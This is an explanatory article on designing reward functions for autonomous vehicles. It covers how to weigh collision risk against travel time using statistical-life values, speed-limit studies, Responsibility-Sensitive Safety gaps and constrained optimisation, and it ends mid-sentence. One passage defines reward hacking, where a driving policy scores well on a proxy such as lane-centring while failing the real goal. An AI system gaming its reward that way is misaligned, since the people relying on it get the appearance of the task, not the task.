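# Specifying rewards for autonomous vehicles: road safety against travel time and cost

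## What a driving reward function has to weigh

A computer in an autonomous vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver, so it needs a way to choose between possible actions. In much of the research, a formula scores what the car does, and the software looks for the behaviour with the best score. In reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator, this formula is called a reward function.

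Any driving reward function sets, deliberately or by accident, how much delay is worth how much risk. A car that slows down at every blind corner arrives later and hits fewer people. The stakes are large on both sides. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 1.19 million road deaths a year. Almost everyone who travels by road loses some time to caution, their own or other people's. People disagree about the right rate of exchange between delay and risk, who should set it, and whether to look for one at all.

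### Policy, reward and return

A policy is the rule by which the vehicle chooses an action in each situation: given these sensor readings, brake this hard and steer this much. A reward function scores each step of a drive, a step often being a tenth or a fifth of a second. The sum of those scores is the return of the drive. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, write it as

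$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} R(s_t,\,a_t,\,s_{t+1})$$

Here τ is the whole drive, a sequence of situations *s* and actions *a*. At each step, the reward function *R* takes as input the situation before the action, the action, and the situation that follows.

A single drive is poor evidence about a policy, since the same policy may meet an empty street on Monday and a running child on Tuesday. Learning therefore maximises the expected return, the average of *G* over all the drives that the policy might produce, with likely drives counting for more than unlikely ones:

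$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,G(\tau)\,]$$

This average accounts for small risks by weighting each outcome by its probability. If a collision scores −1,000 and happens on one drive in a thousand, it lowers the expected return by 1, as much as a certain loss of 1 on every drive would. A small chance of disaster can therefore be traded against a few seconds of certain delay.

Many papers also discount future rewards. They multiply a reward *t* steps ahead by γ to the power *t*, where γ is slightly below 1, often 0.99. Discounting helps learning, but it also makes late rewards worth less than early ones, which affects the effective penalty for delay.

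Engineers who build planners (programs that search for a good path ahead) tend to speak of a cost function, which the planner minimises. Knox and colleagues point out that multiplying a cost by −1 turns it into a reward. So the dispute over delay and risk doesn't depend on whether a company trains its cars by reinforcement learning or programs them in some older way.

### What a drive affects, and whom

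Knox and colleagues, who audited the rewards in 19 publications, name eight things that a drive affects:

- progress to the destination
- time spent driving
- collisions
- obedience to the law
- fuel consumption
- wear on the vehicle
- the passengers' experience
- effects on the world outside the car, which include people in other cars, pedestrians, cyclists, the public body that maintains the road, pollution and the climate

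Several of these are hard to measure, let alone weigh. Measuring progress as the share of the route covered can give the same score to services that passengers would value differently. A taxi service that always drops its passengers exactly halfway has the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, yet Knox and colleagues say they would certainly choose the one that cancels for their own commutes. Breaking the law brings fines, hours lost in court and perhaps time in jail, which are measured in different units. A passenger can also have a bad experience on a perfectly safe drive, for instance when the car brakes later than the passenger would have, and for a second or two nobody inside knows whether it has detected the obstacle.

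The stakeholders include passengers, taxi and ride-sharing companies, manufacturers and regulators, as well as nearby pedestrians, cyclists, residents and society at large. How much each should count will differ between manufacturers, and even for one car as it moves between regions with different driving cultures. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a given reward function serves its stakeholders well.

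The reward functions used in research cover a narrower range of factors. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed around 100 papers that use CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. The most common components of the rewards in these papers include penalties for collisions, terms for keeping to a desired speed and penalties for straying from the lane centre.

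### Two tensions that are easy to confuse

A driving reward function has to weigh safety against time, and one traveller's interests against everyone else's. These conflicts can coincide, as when a passenger is in a hurry and the public wants caution, but either can easily occur without the other. Someone who takes the bends too fast on an empty mountain road is risking their own safety to save their own time, and hardly anyone else is affected. A car that squeezes into a gap on the motorway and makes the driver behind brake takes some of that driver's time and comfort, perhaps without putting anybody in danger.

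Some recent designs account separately for inconvenience to other road users. In a highway-merge example, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) includes a rule about the braking that the merging car forces on the car behind it, alongside rules on collisions, a three-second gap and comfort. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) focuses instead on the passenger, who can request fast driving. The reward then favours speed and travel time over comfort, while a large collision penalty is meant to keep collision avoidance the top priority. Any extra risk from the higher speed falls partly on other people, who did not request it.

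A car that drives slowly, perhaps to protect a pedestrian, delays the people behind it as well as its own passenger. If it loses ten seconds at the head of a queue and each of the twenty cars behind it loses the same ten seconds, those twenty cars lose 200 seconds in total, compared with ten for the cautious car.

Two reward designs for intersections account for more than one vehicle's progress. In *SIGN-MAPPO* (2026), each vehicle's reward has seven individual terms, including delay, risk and collision, plus a shared term for how well the intersection discharges traffic and how far queues build up. Yu and colleagues let a roadside unit control all the connected automated vehicles at a junction and reward it for the sum of their progress, so holding one car back can increase the reward if several others get through. The sum covers only those vehicles, so the progress term omits the time that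 pedestrians and ordinary drivers spend waiting.

Rewards for a single car usually leave the matter out. Delavari and colleagues sort the rewards they found into sixteen named kinds of term plus a mixed remainder, and none of the sixteen measures delay to other road users. (They excluded work on several cooperating vehicles, which is where one would expect to find it, so the gap is partly a product of their selection.)

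### A typical reward, term by term

Designers usually combine the objectives in a weighted sum. They multiply each objective by a fixed weight and add the results to get a single number, called a scalar reward. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) call this common practice, but criticize such sums because they are difficult to tune and depend heavily on context.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dreamer-SAC*, offer a clear specimen. They train a simulated car on a curving multi-lane highway with roughly 30 other vehicles per kilometre. At every step it receives

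$$R=\beta_d\,(x_t-x_{t-1})+\beta_s\,\frac{v}{v_{\max}}-\beta_c\,\frac{|y_t|}{w_{\text{lane}}}+R_{\text{term}}$$

where the first two terms count only if the car is driving in the right direction.

| Term | What it measures | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | distance gained along the lane since the last step | weight 1.0 |
| Speed | current speed as a share of the expected maximum | weight 0.1 |
| Lane position | distance from the lane centre as a share of lane width | weight 1.0, subtracted |
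| Arrival | completing the route | +10, once |
| Failure | a collision, or leaving the road | −40, once |

*Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the same terms in almost the same form, so the example is not unusual.

The weights determine how much of one objective offsets another. With distance in metres, the penalty for a collision cancels the reward for 40 metres of progress. A collision also ends the drive, so the car loses whatever reward it would have received on the rest of the route.

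The penalty for delay is harder to find, since no term measures it. Over a completed route, the progress term adds up to the length of the route, however long the drive takes. The speed term behaves the same way, because a car at half speed collects half as much per step over twice as many steps. For a car that keeps to the middle of its lane, delay is in effect penalized only as a by-product of two training settings. The discount factor of 0.99 reduces a reward 100 steps away to about 37% of its face value, and a drive may last no more than 300 steps.

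Other papers penalize delay explicitly. In *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026), two vehicles move on a grid. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, reaching the goal adds 20 and each collision event subtracts 100. One collision therefore counts as much as 100 steps of delay, and, ignoring later effects, saving one step justifies up to one extra percentage point of collision risk. Readers may find that rate absurd, but they can see it and dispute it.

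Some rewards multiply terms as well as adding them. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies progress by factors of at most 1 for lane alignment, speed, time to collision and other measures, so progress counts for less when the driving is bad. It then subtracts separate penalties for near-critical situations, and if there is a collision, it sets the return for the whole 3.2-second stretch of driving to −5.

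Yu and colleagues tuned their reward weights by experiment over repeated training runs, giving priority to avoiding collisions. They settled on a penalty of 50 for a collision and a bonus of 100 when all the cars get through. The exact values may not matter much, at least for some purposes. *Driving is a Game* (2025) reports that changing the weights had only a minor effect on its planner's results on a standard test, whereas removing a term, above all the progress term, made the results noticeably worse. This is reassuring to the extent that the test measures the right thing.

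### Proxies and the Pareto front

A reward for keeping to the middle of the lane is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, which in this case is orderly and safe driving. Distance to other road users is often used as a proxy too. *Mining the Long Tail* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) describes a reward that includes a penalty when the car comes closer to others than a safe margin, and the penalty grows with the square of the shortfall. Collisions are rare, but distances are available at every moment, so the proxy gives the learning algorithm much more information to learn from.

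A proxy can reward behaviour that works against the goal it stands for. For example, a reward for staying centred in the lane favours the wrong action when a cyclist wobbles at the lane's edge. Scoring well on the proxy while doing badly on the goal is called reward hacking. Knox and colleagues connect it with Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

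However, bad behaviour doesn't always mean the reward is bad. One variant of the program that Li and colleagues tested learned to stand still to avoid the collision penalty. Its average return was −2.6, against 371.4 for the full version, so the reward function scored standing still poorly and the fault was in the learning.

A Pareto front is the set of policies that cannot be improved on one objective without loss on another. Li and colleagues drove four trained policies over a longer road network, and the results show what the idea is good for:

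| Policy | Average speed (km/h) | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 25.1 | 3.72 |
| Dreamer-SAC | 25.5 | 1.56 |
| SAC | 28.0 | 1.68 |
| DreamerV3 | 39.7 | 2.88 |

The policies are named after their learning algorithms, and the collision rates come from research software in a simulator. PPO is slower than each of the others and collides more often, so anyone who prefers more speed and fewer collisions can discard it, however they weigh the two. Among the remaining three, every gain in speed comes with more collisions, so the data alone can't determine which is best. None of the four policies compared here beats any of these three on both measures, but a better algorithm could beat them all.

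### The crossing example

The following case is invented, numbers included. The figures are round so that the arithmetic stays easy, and they describe no real crosswalk.

A car with one occupant approaches a crosswalk. A parked van hides it, so the car cannot detect a person stepping out until late. The car can pass at one of three speeds:

| Speed | Delay | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|
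| Fast | none | 10 in 100 million |
| Middle | 3 seconds | 4 in 100 million |
| Slow | 10 seconds | 2 in 100 million |

Time is worth $20 an hour, and a collision costs $1 million.

All three speeds lie on the Pareto front, since each reduction in risk adds travel time. The first three seconds of delay reduce the risk by 6 in 100 million, and the next seven reduce it by only 2 in 100 million more. Both tensions are also present, since the occupant loses the time and most of the danger falls on whoever is behind the van. Cars queuing behind the autonomous vehicle would add to the delay, but the example leaves them out for now.

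There are four approaches to trading off safety against travel time. One is to measure harm and delay in the same unit and choose the speed with the lowest total. Knox and colleagues suggest money as the unit, since governments already put monetary values on small reductions in the risk of death. Another is to set the highest acceptable chance of a collision and choose the fastest speed that stays within that limit. A third is to keep the objectives separate, either by presenting the Pareto front for somebody to choose from or by ranking the objectives, as Abouelazm and colleagues do. The last is to get the trade-off from the people who bear the delay and the risk, for instance by inferring the weights from their preferences. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) proposes a method for inferring these weights without trial drives.

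## First view: put one price on harm and delay

When legislators raise a speed limit, they accept some additional deaths in return for shorter journeys, even if nobody writes down a figure. People who drive to a shop when they could have stayed at home accept a much smaller risk for a much smaller gain. Supporters of the first view argue that since governments and road users already trade risk for time, the designer of an autonomous vehicle should state the rate at which it does so, use the same rate everywhere and let others check it.

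The case for using one price everywhere doesn't depend on what the price is. Suppose two identical streets each have the hidden crosswalk from the crossing example, and a car passes the first at the slow speed and the second at the fast speed, perhaps because two engineers tuned the two situations separately. It loses 10 seconds in all and has a combined collision risk of 12 in 100 million. A car that takes both at the middle speed loses 6 seconds and has a combined risk of 8 in 100 million. The second car is safer and faster, so people would prefer it whether they cared only about safety or only about time. A planner that applies one price to both streets avoids the first car's mistake, because the same speed has the lowest total cost on both.

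A stated price is also easier to inspect. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues that they had adjusted the terms or weights of their reward functions by trial and error until the trained car behaved as they wanted. An outsider can't easily tell from such weights how much risk the designers accept to save a minute. If a company publishes that its cars count a death as $14 million and an hour of delay as $20, a regulator can object to either number, compare it with the government's own, and work out which manoeuvres would change with a different number.

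### A reward function in dollars

If a designer measures every attribute of a drive in money, the attributes can be added up without weights. Knox and colleagues propose a financial utility function that scores a drive by the expected change in net profit it causes, summed over all stakeholders. Fuel and repairs already have prices. For outcomes that nobody buys directly, such as a lower risk of injury, designers would estimate what people are willing to pay. Researchers already use money as the objective in tasks such as stock trading and tax collection, but Knox and colleagues knew of nobody who had done so for autonomous driving. Their proposal is two paragraphs long and leaves most of the details open.

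For a single manoeuvre, the core of such a function is short. If the manoeuvre causes a delay *d*, an hour is worth *w*, and each kind of harm *k* has probability *p* and cost *c*, then its expected cost is

$$C = w\,d+\sum_k p_k\,c_k$$

and the reward is −*C*. The formula assumes that a large enough saving of time can always offset a small enough risk, an assumption that "Can a single number express the trade-off?" examines.

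When we sum over all stakeholders, payments between them cancel out. If a passenger pays a $200 fine, the city receives $200 and the total doesn't change, so speeding affects the total only through the danger it creates and the time police and courts spend on it. Economists treat fuel tax the same way. *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?* (van Benthem, 2015), discussed below, includes tax in the price of petrol when calculating what faster driving costs the driver, but excludes it when calculating what it costs society.

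Designers also have to avoid counting the same damage twice. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair bills both include damage to the car. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to objects outside the car, and repairs, and counting repairs only once.

Realistic prices can make learning harder. In the grid-based reward from the first section, one collision counts as much as 100 steps of delay. With time at $20 an hour, a collision that costs $1 million counts as much as 1.8 billion steps of a tenth of a second. An untrained program that crashes often may correctly learn that it should not drive at all, and then it gathers no experience to improve from. Knox and colleagues propose starting training with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

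### The value of a statistical life

The largest price in the formula is usually the one for a death. The value of a statistical life is the total people would pay for small cuts in risk that add up to one death avoided. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million to avoid, on average, one death among them. None of them has named a price for certain death, and most would presumably refuse to.

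The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) currently uses this figure. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date, gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The value was $9.1 million for 2012 and $11.6 million for 2020; Knox and colleagues quote the 2020 value. The department has kept its 2013 method but adjusts the result for changes in prices and real incomes, so a company that copied the 2020 value into its software would now undervalue a life by nearly a fifth.

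Many other countries lack the data to estimate values of their own. *Income elasticities and global values of a statistical life* recommends that they start from a US base value of $9.6 million and adjust it for the difference in income. If the value rises in proportion to income, a country with a quarter of US income per head would use $2.4 million.

Most estimates come from wages. Kniesner and Viscusi (2022), in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks*, call the extra pay for dangerous jobs the most enduring measure of how people make decisions about their own safety. For example, suppose two jobs are alike except that each year one kills an additional 1 in 10,000 workers and pays $1,000 more. Ten thousand workers in the dangerous job together receive an extra $10 million for one additional expected death, which gives a value of $10 million per death.

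Real jobs never differ only in risk. A dangerous job may also be dirty or far from home, and an analyst who overlooks this will attribute to the danger some of the pay that compensates for those other drawbacks. In *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004) give this kind of omission as one of their two main criticisms of the literature. The estimates also vary widely. Van Benthem cites a review of 49 studies in which the mean estimate was about $7 million and the standard deviation was $5.6 million.

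### The value of travel time

USDOT values an hour of travel at a percentage of hourly income that depends on the purpose, mode and distance of the trip. Under the guidelines that van Benthem applied, an hour of business travel counts at 100% of the average wage, a local personal trip at 50% and a personal trip between cities at 70%. California's transport department, Caltrans (2026), lists the federal values as $21.80 an hour for local personal travel and $28.20 between cities, and notes that waiting time counts double. The $20 an hour in the crossing example is therefore close to the federal value for local personal travel.

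Economists infer these values from choices between time and money. A driver who pays a $4 toll to save ten minutes values an hour at $24 or more. One study of such choices, which van Benthem cites, estimated the value of an hour at 93% of the average wage, but the toll road ran through an affluent area, so the figure may be too high for other places. Wolff (2014) used petrol prices instead. Fast driving saves time but burns more fuel, so drivers on open roads slow down when petrol prices rise. The time they give up to save a dollar shows roughly what an hour is worth to them, which Wolff estimated at 54% of the average wage.

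The purpose of a trip may matter more than the method. The Victoria Transport Policy Institute, a Canadian research organisation, has proposed valuing travel time at 150% of the wage for business travel, 50% for commuting, 25% for personal trips and zero for leisure and holidays. The zero value is hard to accept as a setting for a car, because on a holiday trip the car would have no reason to save its passengers time, even if it were moving at walking pace.

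### What speed limits reveal

Researchers can infer a price for risk from wages and a price for time from tolls. A change in a speed limit gives the exchange rate between risk and time directly, in hours of travel per life.

In 1974 the US Congress capped speed limits at 55 miles per hour to save fuel. In 1987 it let states raise the limit to 65 on rural interstate highways but not on other roads, and forty states did so at once. Ashenfelter and Greenstone reasoned that a state which chose the higher limit must have valued the hours saved more than the lives lost. If the change saves Δ*h* hours of travel, causes Δ*f* additional deaths, and an hour is worth the wage *w*, the state accepted

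$$V = w\,\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta f}$$

per death. Its own value of a statistical life can't have been higher than *V*, or it would have kept the old limit. The study therefore gives an upper bound.

Ashenfelter and Greenstone had usable data for 21 of the states that raised the limit and 7 that kept it, covering 1982 to 1993. A plain comparison of travel times and deaths showed almost no connection, presumably because people slow down in bad weather and on dangerous roads. So they used only the differences in speed that the new law produced. They compared rural interstates with similar roads where the limit had to stay at 55, and states that raised the limit with states that didn't.

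In *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004) report that drivers sped up by about 2.5 miles per hour, or 4%, and fatality rates rose by roughly 35%. In The Daily Princetonian's *Professors calculate monetary statistical value of human life* (2002), Ashenfelter gave the totals as 45 million hours saved and 360 lives lost, or 125,000 hours per life. At an average hourly wage of $12.33 in 1997 dollars, the time saved was worth $1.54 million per life lost.

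The estimate is rough, and in the working-paper version of the study Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002) put the sampling error at perhaps a third of the value. Estimates for single states run from −$1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, a spread that chance alone could explain. Ashenfelter and Greenstone used this spread to test their second complaint about the literature, that journals prefer striking results. The average over all 21 states was $1.14 million, but only three states had statistically significant results on their own, and those three averaged $2.31 million. If each state had been a separate study and journals had accepted only the significant ones, the published average would have been about twice the average for all states.

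The result can be read as a price that voters accept only if legislators knew what the higher limit would do and acted on behalf of a typical driver. Ashenfelter and Greenstone find both plausible, because a widely distributed report had summarised the effects of speed in 1984 and no state later reversed its decision. Van Benthem is less sure, because official documents hardly ever mentioned non-fatal accidents, pollution or health. He thinks governments may simply have given drivers what they wanted.

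His own study covers California, Oregon and Washington and uses the speed limit changes of 1987 and 1996. It compares roads within the same state, using hourly measurements of traffic speed, records of all highway accidents, pollution readings and Californian birth records. Raising the limit by 10 miles per hour increased actual speeds by 3 to 4 miles per hour. Accidents increased by 9–15% and fatal accidents by 34–60%. Carbon monoxide near the affected roads rose by 14–24%, and the rate of fetal deaths by 9%.

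Van Benthem then calculated how low the value of a statistical life would have to be for the 1987 increase to pay off. The answer depends heavily on which costs are in the sum:

| Costs included | Higher limit pays off if a life is worth less than (2006 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Fatal accidents | $5.08 million |
| … and non-fatal accidents | $3.70 million |
| … and fuel and climate damage | $2.78 million |
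| … and infant and fetal health | $1.96 million |
| … and adult health | $0.87 million |
| Only the costs that the driver bears | $6.02 million |

The US Environmental Protection Agency's value at the time was about $7.4 million in the same dollars, with a low estimate of $3.7 million. If only fatal accidents were counted, the higher limit would have passed at the low estimate. Adding injuries made it a close call, and adding the remaining costs made it fail clearly. A vehicle whose reward function prices only deaths and delay will therefore drive too fast by its designers' own standards. How much too fast is uncertain, because van Benthem describes the adult health effects as contested and expects that raising the limit from 55 to 65 would add little pollution with today's cleaner cars.

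The official prices give more weight to safety relative to time than the legislators in these studies did. At $14.2 million a life and $28.20 an hour, USDOT's values for travel between cities equate one death with about 500,000 hours. The states accepted one death for every 125,000 vehicle hours saved, or about 210,000 hours of people's time at the 1.7 occupants per car that van Benthem assumes. So a car that follows current federal prices would not make the trade-off that the states accepted in 1987. Anyone who wants one price still has to decide whether to take it from the labour market or from political decisions, and the two can lead to different speeds on the same road.

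### The crossing example, priced

With time at $20 an hour and a collision at $1 million, the three speeds cost:

| Speed | Cost of delay | Expected cost of collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | $0.000 | $0.100 | $0.100 |
| Middle | $0.017 | $0.040 | $0.057 |
| Slow | $0.056 | $0.020 | $0.076 |

The middle speed is the cheapest. If a collision costs $2 million, the totals become $0.200, $0.097 and $0.096, and the slow speed becomes the cheapest by about a tenth of a cent.

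The switching points are more useful than the totals because they show how much people can disagree about the price of a collision and still agree about what the car should do. The first three seconds of delay cost 1.7 cents and remove a risk of 6 in 100 million, so they are worth it if a collision costs more than about $278,000. The next seven seconds cost 3.9 cents and remove a risk of 2 in 100 million, so they are worth it only if a collision costs more than about $1.94 million. Anyone whose price lies between these two figures should choose the middle speed, and that range is wide, since the upper figure is seven times the lower.

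The price of a collision also depends on its severity. If 7% of collisions kill the pedestrian, deaths alone account for $1 million of the price at USDOT's value. If 14% do, deaths account for $2 million, and the car should slow down a lot. The example uses the same collision cost at every speed to keep the arithmetic short, but faster impacts do more harm to pedestrians, which strengthens the case for the slower speeds.

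### Objections to a single price

Willingness to pay depends on the ability to pay. If a taxi company set the value of time by each passenger's income, the fast speed would be the cheapest at the crossing for any passenger whose time was worth more than $72 an hour. The person behind the van would then face two and a half times the risk because of the passenger's income. The usual reply is to use the same values for everyone, as US agencies do. They raise the value of life as the nation gets richer but don't vary it between rich and poor. Van Benthem also uses one value of life for the whole country, although he thinks an ideal analysis would use individual values. Uniform values seem clearly better for a car that endangers strangers, but poorer passengers may face higher fares or longer trips in return for more safety than they would have chosen for themselves.

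Critics of equal values want some lives to count for more. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission set the value for people under 18 at twice the adult value in 2024, up to about $26 million, and withdrew the rule on 24 February 2026. The commission's notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had written in 2023 that there was "no sound rationale" for the commission's approach. At the crossing, doubling the price changes the answer from middle to slow. A designer who accepted the higher value for children would have cars slow down more on streets near schools, even where a collision was no more likely than elsewhere.

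Another objection is that the people who gain the time are often not the people who bear the risk. Van Benthem counted a pedestrian's death as a cost to others and split the cost of a multi-vehicle collision evenly among the drivers. On that basis, driving faster made sense for any driver who valued a life at less than about $6 million, but it left society as a whole worse off at any value above $0.9–2.0 million. If all the harm at the crossing falls on the pedestrian, the passenger's own costs are zero at the fast speed, 1.7 cents at the middle speed and 5.6 cents at the slow speed, so a selfish passenger would always choose the fast speed.

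The proposal of Knox and colleagues deals with selfishness, because it adds up costs over everybody and so still picks the middle speed, but it doesn't deal with compensation. A cent gained by the passenger offsets a cent's worth of danger to the pedestrian, though the passenger pays the pedestrian nothing. Defenders can answer that most people walk on some days and ride on others, so gains and losses roughly even out over a lifetime. That answer is reasonable for an office worker who takes taxis, but weak for a child who lives on a street that the taxis use as a short cut. The section "Whose time and whose risk are counted" covers this further, along with the cost of delay to other road users.

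*Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025) explains how the US agency that regulates lorries and buses puts a price on injuries. The agency grades each injury by severity, values the lost quality of life as a fraction of the value of a statistical life, and adds medical expenses, lost productivity and legal costs. Van Benthem's values, in 2006 dollars, were about $319,000 for an incapacitating injury, $78,000 for a lesser one and $7,700 for a crash that damaged only property.

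Fear is harder to price. Knox and colleagues consider asking passengers to rate each ride, but people report their own experience unreliably and might find the questions a nuisance. They suggest looking at whether passengers book the same service again. That could give a price for a passenger's fear, since a company knows what a lost customer costs. A pedestrian who jumps back from the kerb isn't a customer, so there are no repeat bookings to check. Leaving that fear out of the reward function prices it at zero, which is probably less accurate than a rough guess.

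The last objection is that the usual value of time may be too high for passengers, because most of the estimates above come from people who were driving. A passenger who can read, work or sleep may mind a longer trip less, and a designer who uses the usual value would then make the car drive faster than its passengers want. At the crossing, the slow speed becomes the cheapest once an hour is worth less than about $10.30, as it would be for a passenger who minds delay half as much as a driver does. In van Benthem's study, replacing the after-tax wage with USDOT's lower values cut the driver's own break-even value of life from $6.02 million to $2.36 million.

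This is a reason to change the price, which the method allows. It also doesn't apply to everyone the car delays. A slower taxi reaches its next customer later, and the federal guidance counts that customer's waiting time double. The drivers queuing behind the taxi still have to drive, so their time is worth as much as before.

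## Second view: treat safety as a limit, not a price

Under the second view, the designer decides how much collision risk is acceptable, and the car saves as much time as it can within that limit. No time saving justifies exceeding it. The appeal is partly moral, since a pedestrian behind a parked van never agreed to take on more risk to save the passenger time. There is also a technical argument. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argue that a penalty large enough to make collisions extremely rare is also too large to learn from.

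### Why a huge penalty is hard to learn from

Suppose a car is learning to overtake. Every attempt without an accident has a return between −1 and 1, higher for a smooth, completed manoeuvre and lower for staying stuck behind the other car. An accident has a return of −*r*, and the designer has to choose *r*.

If a policy causes an accident with probability *p*, and the penalty for an accident is *r*, accidents lower its expected return by *pr*. A reckless policy that completes more overtakes can gain at most 2 in ordinary return, so the expected penalty is certain to outweigh the gain only if *pr* is more than 2. To hold the accident probability to *p*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore require *r* to be much larger than 1/*p*. For a probability of one in a billion, the penalty must be many billions.

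Such a penalty makes the return vary enormously from drive to drive. The variance of the return is

$$\mathrm{Var}[R]=\mathbb{E}[R^2]-(\mathbb{E}[R])^2$$

Accidents alone contribute *pr*² to the first term, and the other drives can only add to it. The average return can't be further from zero than *pr* + (1 − *p*). So

$$\mathrm{Var}[R]\;\ge\; p\,r^2-(p\,r+1-p)^2\;\approx\; p\,r^2$$

where the approximation holds because *p* is tiny and *r* is at least 1/*p*.

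If *p* is one in a billion and *r* is 10 billion (ten times 1/*p*), the variance is about 10¹¹ and the standard deviation about 316,000, while ordinary returns differ by at most 2. The program would need about 10 trillion drives to measure one policy's average return with a standard error of 0.1. Learning is harder still, because the program also has to estimate how changing each of its parameters would affect that average.

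Nearly all the training data contain no accidents. Even after a billion drives, there is a 37% chance that the program hasn't had one, and until it does, the reckless policy looks better. Subtracting a baseline from each return is a standard way to reduce variance, but the same rare accidents make the baseline just as hard to estimate.

This argument applies to programs that learn from their own accidents. A planner like the one described under the first view multiplies the estimated probability of an accident by a price, so it can take accidents into account without having had one. Designers can also make a simulator produce dangerous situations more often than real roads do, or penalise near misses. The variance is a good reason not to rely on one enormous penalty during training, but it doesn't show that pricing harm is wrong.

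It also makes it hard to check that a car respects a limit on the probability of an accident. In a later paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the human death rate at one per million hours of driving and assume that society will demand one per billion hours from machines. Showing by test driving that a car meets this rate would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

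### A learned policy inside fixed constraints

The remedy in the 2016 paper is to take collision avoidance out of the learned part of the system. A learned policy chooses what the car should try to do, and a conventional planner with fixed constraints chooses the path.

The learned policy outputs what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes in steps of half a lane, and a label for every other vehicle nearby. Each label is an instruction to give way to that vehicle, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. The planner then scores each possible path over the next second by how well it fits these desires. If the label is "give way", for instance, a path scores worse when the car would reach the crossing point less than half a second after the other vehicle.

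The planner trades those costs off against each other only among paths that satisfy the constraints. It rejects any path that leaves the roadway or comes close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same moment, no matter how much time the path would save. The learned policy still maximises an expected reward, but that reward no longer needs a penalty in the billions.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried this on a double merge, where cars arrive from both sides and many must cross to the other side before the road divides. The policy first imitated human drivers, then trained in a simulator against earlier versions of itself. They call the result a demonstration because it used proprietary software and data, and they give no collision figures. The paper offers a good reason for this design but little evidence of how safe it is.

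### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Fixed constraints have to specify how close is too close. In the 2017 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do this with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. They want a car that never causes an accident and allows for reasonable mistakes by others. They don't promise that an RSS car will never be in an accident, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it. They also want the car to drive with some agility, because a car that is too defensive confuses other drivers and blocks traffic.

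The rule for following another car starts from a bad case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at a rate *b*max. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond, and during that time it is still accelerating at a rate *a*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*min. The gap has to cover the difference between the two stopping distances:

$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}$$

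Here *v*r is the rear car's speed and *v*f is the front car's speed. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, and the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time. The rear car then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The minimum gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres, or about 2.8 seconds of driving at 20 metres per second.

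These values are only illustrative, but changing them shows how the assumptions affect traffic flow. The table keeps the speeds and the other assumptions the same and takes each car to be 5 metres long:

| Response time | Rear car's assumed braking | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 36.3 m | 1,740 |
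| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | 2,670 |

The lane carries more than twice as many cars with the least cautious pair of assumptions as with the most cautious pair. But if the road is wet and the rear car can brake at only 4 m/s², the 22-metre gap is 18 metres too short. So although RSS assigns no value to delay, whoever sets its parameters decides how much delay people will accept for protection against hard braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want to settle these values with regulators. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes a similar point about the rules as a whole: the difference between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

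The same reasoning can set a speed for a hidden crosswalk. Suppose the car can first detect a pedestrian 8 metres ahead, responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s². It can stop in time only if its speed is no more than about 7.2 metres per second, or 26 km/h. This calculation doesn't require the probability that somebody will step out, which is hard to estimate. But ignoring that probability also means that the car passes the crosswalk as slowly at four in the morning as it does when school lets out.

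### Constrained optimisation

Another way to set a limit is to cap the expected amount of harm. Researchers call the standard formulation a constrained Markov decision process. Besides a reward, every step of a drive has a cost, for example 1 if there is a collision and 0 if there isn't. The designer sets a limit *d* on the expected total cost, and the program looks for the policy that solves

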